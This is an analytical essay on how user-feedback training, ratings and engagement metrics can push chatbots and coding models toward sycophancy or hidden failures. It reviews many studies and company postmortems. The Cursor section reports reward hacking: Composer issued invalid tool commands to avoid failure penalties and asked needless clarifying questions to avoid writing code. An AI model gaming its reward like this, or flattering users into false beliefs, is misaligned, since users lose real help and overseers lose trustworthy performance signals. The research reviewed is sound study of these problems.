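Coding tools should be a favourable case for training on user feedback, and Cursor has published two accounts of it. The first, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, concerns a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

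0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for later suggestions it might lead to.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Programmers would get as much useful help as before, with 210 fewer interruptions. Feedback trained this model to make fewer suggestions, whereas a system designed only to get attention would be expected to make more. The model could learn this because the reward penalized rejected suggestions. For a chatbot, a missing heart reaction is a weaker penalty, because nearly every message goes without one.

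Cursor's second account is about Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the new version's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, according to Jackson and colleagues. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the improvement. When Chai deliberately delayed its chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

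Composer also learned two ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing one on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward.

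Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such hacks hard to hide. But they caught the second one through their own monitoring and don't mention user complaints. A programmer who gets a sensible-sounding question has no particular reason to object. Users' ability to judge code therefore protected them better against bad code than against a model that avoided writing code. Still, both hacks were easy to describe and had a clear remedy.

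Reward hacking can also happen without user feedback. Cursor reported in May 2026 that Composer 2.5 had found unexpected shortcuts in artificial tasks scored by automatic software tests. A developer who replaced ratings with automatic tests would still have to look for hacks, but different ones.

### How a better model can lose

Users change what they ask for once they see what a model can do, so an A/B test can favour the worse model. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which people ask for help with emails. Both models write a usable routine email 90% of the time. On difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine emails are also more often excellent, and a user who gets an excellent one trusts the model with a difficult email next.

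Each model has 100 users, 90 of whom make a second request. The old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. The old model succeeds on 83.3% of these second requests and the new one on 72.2%. If the new model had received the old one's requests, it would have succeeded on 87.8%. Its better replies raise its success rate by 4.4 percentage points, but the harder requests it attracts lower the rate by 15.6. A company that looks only at the overall success rate would keep the old model.

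Conversely, a model can raise its success rate by steering people towards easy requests, without getting better at any of them. Something similar may have happened in Meta's test, because Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt, not per user. Suppose one conversation in a hundred gets a heart and conversations average ten prompts, so the rate is 0.1%. If premature goodbyes shorten conversations to nine prompts, the rate rises by 11%, though users give no more hearts. That increase is larger than the whole gain at a weight of 0.1. Counting hearts per user would show whether this happened.

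Li recommends that companies report what each group asked for and how the models did on each kind of task. A company could also give both models the same fixed prompts, but this would miss how users adapt. Running the live test for longer gives users time to discover what a new model does well and lets the novelty wear off, but the two groups' requests may also grow less alike. Companies often discard the first days of a test to remove novelty effects, which gives more weight to the later requests.

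### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies ranked posts by predicted engagement long before chatbot companies trained on engagement, and researchers have compared these rankings with what users say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

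Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so it had succeeded by the company's measure. Participants preferred its tweets to those in the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because companies test for retention and people return to what they enjoy. Participants reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

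The researchers then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets for each person by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the person's political opponents and fewer attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. A company that stopped counting likes and asked users what they wanted could therefore still build a product that affirms their existing views. The pool of tweets was small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so results might differ at full scale.

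Engagement favours different content on different platforms. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between the feed on X, formerly Twitter, and users' values. People were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, according to Stanford University (2026). On Meta AI, by contrast, people gave hearts to warm, encouraging responses. The evidence from social media therefore supports the view that engagement and considered preferences can diverge, but it can't show that chatbots will drift towards flattery.

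An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, suggests that companies have alternatives to engagement feeds. It randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). The engagement feed amplified toxic posts and made people think the country was more polarized. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that a feed that limited extreme users and better represented the whole conversation reduced divisive content, and that people enjoyed the site more.

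Some effects on users may outlast the product that caused them. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), people who moved to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. An A/B test of engagement would have recorded only the increase in engagement. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their opinions. If an assistant's flattery changes people's beliefs in a similarly lasting way, withdrawing the model won't reverse the change.

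## What ratings and complaints from real use reveal

Unlike most live tests, records of everyday use can show what people were discussing when they pressed thumbs-up and whether users noticed a fault before the company did. But these users weren't randomly assigned to their conversations, so the records are better for finding patterns than for explaining what causes them.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

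Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined how conversations with Claude could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of Claude 2's reward model.) A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe:

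| Measure | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief or leaves a misperception unchallenged | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude to settle what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

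The last two measures depend heavily on what the user does, so they cover more than sycophancy. The first is closer to sycophancy because when Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it had usually confirmed what the person already thought and seldom invented facts. Users typically asked for more confirmation and built on it.

The researchers checked how common this was in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe categories, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

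Severe cases are so rare that even a low rate of grading errors could distort the figure for them. Opus 4.5 came within one level of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, but if it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would add up to 0.05%, most of the reported figure.

Most conversations have no rating, so Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave about 80% of them a thumbs-up. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate, and this held across subjects.

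The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Ratings were still above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had acted against their own values or taken on a value judgment that wasn't theirs. In the larger sample, about 50 users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe in conspiracies mostly kept believing in them, even after ending relationships or losing money.

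This contrast fits the drift view well, because people can't mark down a mistake they haven't recognized. But some of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They identified adopted beliefs partly by comments such as "you've opened my eyes", and regretted actions by expressions of regret. Someone who has just thanked Claude is likely to press thumbs-up whether or not the belief is false. The low ratings also come only from people who returned to the conversation to say what had gone wrong, so someone who pressed thumbs-up on a draft, sent it and regretted it the next day would count as satisfied.

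### Other explanations for the high ratings

The people who rate Claude choose to do so, and they may differ from those who don't. The researchers also matched each rating to the whole conversation up to that point, so a user may have liked something other than the part that Opus 4.5 flagged. The data also can't show how the same person would have rated a franker reply, which would require a randomized experiment.

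Timing may also explain part of the gap. The comparison pools all the months, and both the thumbs-up rate and the share of flagged conversations rose during 2025. Suppose Opus 4.5 flagged 2% of conversations in each month up to May 2025 and 6% in each month from June to October. With the monthly thumbs-up rates that Sharma and colleagues report, flagged conversations would have an average thumbs-up rate of 81.1%, against 79.8% overall, even if users rated them like other conversations from the same month. Timing could therefore produce a small gap but not a large one, and comparing conversations within each month would remove its effect.

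Flagged conversations increased fastest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the increase took several months. People also rated more conversations about personal subjects as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the share of flagged conversations rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

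Better models could even have caused the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 ratings concern ordinary mistakes and 20, or 2%, concern flagged conversations. If better models eliminate 300 of the ratings about mistakes and nothing else changes, the same 20 make up 2.9% of the remaining 700.

The researchers also found that more of a subject's conversations tended to be flagged in months when the subject was popular. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health, but −0.92 for software development. I wouldn't put much weight on this. Any two quantities that both rise steadily over about 14 months will correlate strongly, and if one rises while the other falls, the correlation will be strongly negative.

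### What Anthropic's reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model also favoured these conversations, as users seemed to. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations whose last message invited a distorting reply, such as by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to choose among them. Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported the distortion.

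Picking the reward model's top-scoring reply from a larger set, up to all 32, made little difference to how often that reply supported the distortion. The preference for distortion that the raw ratings suggested was therefore weak or absent in the reward model. Its scores didn't discourage distortion either, although less distorting replies were often available. Full reinforcement learning might have a different effect, because best-of-N sampling poorly predicted its results in the earlier experiments with Claude 2 and Starling.

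Some of the replies that counted as distorting were mild. In one conversation, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television. Both replies advise keeping to the limit. The reward model gave 1.25 to the one labelled as distorting, which gives firm instructions, and 0.56 to the other, which adds that the parent knows the child best. A parent dealing with a tantrum could reasonably want firm instructions, so the reward model's choice isn't obviously wrong. The researchers also found that their grader sometimes labelled replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

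### Who gives feedback

Rating buttons and what users type can give opposite impressions of how satisfied users are. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers used a language model to look for satisfaction or annoyance in what the developers typed after each reply. It found one or the other in about 8% of turns, and annoyance was about seven times as common as satisfaction. Among Claude's rated conversations, by contrast, thumbs-up was four times as common as thumbs-down.

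Google's developers and Claude's users differ in many ways, but the kind of feedback probably matters too. Users usually have to write what was wrong with an answer to get a better one, but they can move on without comment when satisfied. *WildReward* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% contained negative feedback and about 82% contained no explicit feedback, leaving about 1% that contained praise.

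People with strong feelings rate more often than people with mild ones. In simulations from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the plain average rating missed the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed prior estimates of how often people give positive ratings and how heavily negative ones outweigh them.

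A constant bias would matter less when a company compares two versions, but the new version can change who gives a rating. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 0.5% of them press thumbs-up, while 2% of the 2,000 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The company receives 40 of each and sees 50% approval, though the true figure is 80%. If a warmer version satisfies no more people but gets 0.75% of the satisfied users to press thumbs-up, the company receives 60 thumbs-up and approval rises to 60%, which would look like an improvement in an A/B test.

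Written feedback can also be misleading. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Developers whose messages sounded more positive were more likely to use the assistant again in the following weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

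### Training on what users write

Developers could try to avoid the bias of the buttons by training on these written reactions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried this with conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. They counted direct complaints, rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback. By that broad definition, more than half of what users wrote later in a conversation was feedback, most of it negative.

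Praise was rare and sometimes went to replies that didn't deserve it. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read examples, they found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. On Chatbot Arena, many of these users were trying to get a model to ignore its safety training and used praise to encourage it. Complaints can also be misleading. *WildReward* found users objecting to correct refusals.

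Liu and colleagues trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, to produce more of the replies that users had praised and fewer of those they had criticized, using the method from Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. Vicuna stayed at about 6.1 on MT-Bench, a set of fairly short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 after training on WildChat and to 21.3 after training on the Chatbot Arena data. Mistral, which had started much lower, mostly improved.

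Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticized replies to address each complaint, and trained on the new versions. With WildChat data, this raised Vicuna's score to 6.86 on MT-Bench but lowered it to 23.4 on WildBench. When Vicuna was instead trained on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same prompts without seeing the complaints, it scored 6.38 and 28.0. One explanation the researchers offer is that learning to guess what users left unsaid makes a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

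Some of the noise comes from GPT-4o-mini, which was used to find the feedback in the conversations. In a test on fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and about 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback. A better detector might produce better training data, but it wouldn't stop people from praising harmful replies.

Developers can also use how much users write as feedback, regardless of what they say. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot tuned to get another reply from the user produced more controversial messages than any other version, possibly because such messages provoke replies. Tuning for both long conversations and signs of joy reduced controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

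### Faults that users noticed first

Complaints have worked much better when the quality of a model's replies dropped. In August 2025, Claude users began reporting strange or poor replies. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run its models, and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). The first, starting on August 5, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised this to a peak of 16% on August 31. The other two bugs appeared around August 25. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could keep a model from choosing the most likely next word.

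Anthropic fixed the first bug on September 4, a month after it began, and took two more weeks to roll out the fix everywhere. Negative reports had jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the jump to the change. Users of different models and platforms described different symptoms, so their reports seemed to contradict one another.

The company's own tests hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers. Even continuous tests might have missed the decline at first. Suppose that misdirected requests fail 20 percentage points more often than usual. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the average score falls by 0.16 points, well below the sampling error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test with a score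 of 80%. If 16% are misdirected, the score falls by 3.2 points, which the test might detect. Some users could notice the fault much more easily, because once a request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misdirected message.

Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't reported. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic explains that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. User feedback therefore gave them evidence they might not otherwise have had. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

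Average ratings would have been a poor warning of the bugs. Among the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled, 83.7% had a thumbs-up in July, 83.5% in August and 81.2% in September. The September drop is far too large to be sampling error, but by then users had complained publicly and Anthropic was already deploying fixes. Monthly averages also can't show whether the bugs caused the drop.

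Better engineering might have made the users' help less necessary. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of software. Anthropic promised to use more sensitive tests and run them on its live systems, but also concluded that it needed a "continuous signal from users".

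### Complaints about Claude Code

Half a year later, Claude Code users complained about quality for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This time, three changes to the product caused the complaints. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it began investigating in early March, but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

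Anthropic made the first change on March 4, lowering Claude's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some people complained that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Others then reported that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium. On April 7, after more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change. The first complaints were about the delays from long reasoning, not its benefits, because people who were happy with the old setting had no reason to write. If Anthropic had judged by the setting most users kept, it might have concluded that medium was fine.

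The second change contained a bug. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

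On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing had found no problem, but when the company ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, performance dropped by 3% on one of them. It removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

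These cases are good evidence for the safety-net view, especially because Anthropic admitted that its own checks had failed. But the faults were unpleasant, and programmers could see that their code was worse than the week before. The same users might not have complained about a change that made Claude more pleasant but less honest. Both accounts also cover only faults that Anthropic confirmed, so we can't tell from them how many others users missed.

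### How users notice flattery

Some users recognize flattery, as the complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 showed. To learn how, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT (*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, 2026). They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy because many people describe it without using the term.

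Users could easily spot stock praise at the start of a reply, but detecting unearned agreement took more effort. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed ideas with weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked the same question in a different tone, compared the answer with another company's model, or pretended to be someone else. These methods resemble the researchers' tests described earlier, but people try them only if they already suspect a problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely tested Claude's claims in conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

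Forum users' accounts weren't always reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and thought that versions after May had become too agreeable. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI withdrawing its April update because it was too flattering. Many believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose to keep people using it, but while they could describe the behavior they had seen, they had little evidence about its cause.

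The people posting also disagreed about whether flattery was a fault. The researchers estimated that 9.46% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.96% expressed positive ones. Some people wrote that ChatGPT's validation had helped them through trauma or isolation. The near tie means little, because the researchers counted words from a list, and even a complaint that ChatGPT calls every idea "beautiful" contains a positive word. They also searched for posts about flattery, so the figures don't measure how many ordinary users notice it.

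Many people who noticed flattery dealt with it themselves. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT more critical. Some users had switched to another model or stopped asking for personal advice, and one had learned to skip the compliments and start reading at the answer. In the earlier worked example, every user who noticed flattery gave it a low rating, but the people Noshin and colleagues describe may never have rated it. A user whose custom instructions worked might well have pressed thumbs-up on the franker replies. Those ratings would make the model look less sycophantic than it was for everyone else.

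## Experiments on how people respond to flattering assistants

Researchers have randomly assigned people to more or less flattering assistants and compared how they rate the replies. User ratings mislead a company only if people rate flattery highly when it doesn't serve their interests, so an experiment has to measure both how much people like the assistant and how its advice affects them.

### Advice about a quarrel

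Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns, and the chatbot either took their side or didn't.

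The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering reply, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
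| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

The effects on ratings are moderate. In the live chat, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on quality ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.66 points, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A random person from the flattered group would therefore give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% preference for mild flattery assumed in the earlier example, where training made mild flattery more common.

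A warm tone didn't make the replies significantly more or less persuasive. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so they can't have been knowingly rewarding flattery.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group (they found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval). The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves and dislike the chatbot. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so siding with the participant may sometimes have been good advice. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but participants had nothing at stake in them. All the measurements were taken right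 after the reply or chat, so the experiments can't show whether anyone later failed to apologize.

### Thirty decisions and 54 models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or forecasting a company's earnings. For each, participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a chat of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In every chat, the model had instructions meant to imitate an ordinary assistant, and in half of the chats the instructions also told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

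Even the ordinary version was one-sided, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the participant's leaning. But it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted it would grow. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank, by 0.12 standard deviations. The assistant probably had these effects because it mentioned things people had overlooked, even while agreeing with them.

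The more flattering version, in which 77% of the considerations supported the user, left the gap about as wide as it was without any advice. Participants rated this version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was not quite significant at the 5% level. About 65% wanted the same chatbot overall, so a company would need roughly 7,800 conversations in each arm of an A/B test to have a 50% chance of detecting such a difference. A large company could easily collect that many, and would then reject the more flattering version.

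People rated the more flattering version slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by less than a tenth of a point. This is good evidence for the safety-net view, but the ratings barely reflected the fact that flattery had removed most of the advice's effect on people's decisions. People also felt more certain of their choices after talking to the more flattering version than to the ordinary one.

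Conlon and Schwardmann then sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could be chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering version in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled near the amount of validation users like best.

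This is evidence against a steady drift across the industry, but it is weaker evidence about any particular product. The messages were about the experiment's own decisions, few of which resemble advice about a partner, and the comparison used only each model's first reply. The models also ran with the experiment's system prompt instead of their companies' own. Such a comparison could easily miss a version that a company released and withdrew within days, as OpenAI did with HH.

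People can also like an assistant's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 572 people, including those who served as human advisers. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they discussed the question with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people rated it 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences were significant.

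The experiment could have missed a fairly large effect, since the results are consistent with ChatGPT lowering donations by as much as £10. People might also have trusted ChatGPT for reasons other than flattery, since it wrote eight times as much as the human advisers and gave more facts. But the conversations show how far it accommodated people. When asked directly, the model gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

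Maier and colleagues also criticize Cheng and colleagues for comparing models mainly with Reddit users, who tend to be argumentative. However, Cheng and colleagues report similar results with crowdworkers. The donation experiment also supports Cheng and colleagues, because its human advisers affirmed people less than ChatGPT did, even with nearly the same instructions.

### Three weeks of flattery

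In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group used no AI, and the others had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers chose topics where the user's plan might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

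At the end, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They didn't spend less time with other people. But they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group), and they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends or family.

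The fall in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. The result needs repeating, preferably with a follow-up some months later, because the trial ended with the conversations and can't show whether the effect lasts.

The neutral group provides the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. These outcomes differ slightly from those that Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that some of the harm Cheng and colleagues found came from comparing flattery with criticism, and that a single flattering chat may do little more damage than a neutral one.

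The preference for flattery doesn't depend on that comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people talk briefly to all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

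### Where approval peaks

Approval doesn't keep rising as an assistant becomes more flattering. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to conflicts at work and in private life at five levels of validation:

| Level | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0, critical | Challenges the user's view |
| 1, neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| 2, affirmative | Supports it politely and within limits |
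| 3, sycophantic | Takes the user's side and praises them |
| 4, hyper-sycophantic | Endorses everything and glorifies the user |

About 1,000 people rated the replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at the two highest levels. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but it rose again at the highest level in private relationship conflicts, where people are most likely to want an ally. However, the participants read prepared scenarios, and someone in a real quarrel might be less put off by a reply that glorified them.

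*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a live experiment in which 200 people were assigned to discuss three political questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an objective version told to put accuracy before agreement, the default, and two versions told to flatter. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two flattering versions scored no higher than the default.

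In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. At the end, the objective version still gave the right answer 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the most flattering version 9%. The participants rated the default and most flattering versions similarly, but they were discussing opinions and couldn't see this difference in accuracy. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest preference. Naveed and Fain add that they varied tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

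Cheng and colleagues found that people clearly preferred support to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred ordinary support to extra support. These results are consistent if people dislike criticism, like some support and gain little or nothing from more.

A peak in approval would limit drift, but not necessarily at the right level. Suppose users' ratings peak at level 2 on Yu and Rau's scale, but people make better decisions with an assistant at level 1. A company that follows the ratings would correct a level 4 model by bringing it down to level 2, but it would also move a level 1 model up to level 2. Users would have no reason to complain about either change.

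### Heavy use and loneliness

If people return to an assistant because it flatters them, a company tracking return rates needs to know whether heavy use is good for its users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a four-week trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 adults. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

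People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. If the coefficients are per minute of daily use, as seems likely, ten extra minutes a day were associated with a loneliness score 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale and a dependence score 1 point higher on a five-point scale.

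This link isn't causal evidence, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Suppose some participants broke up with a partner in the second week, became lonelier and turned to ChatGPT for company. The heavy users would then be lonelier at the end even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove the problem, because the break-up came later. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* also describes the link as correlational, not causal. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use ChatGPT more or less.

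People randomly assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text, so the product's design affected how much people used it. But the trial didn't vary flattery. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could have been due to the season or the holidays.

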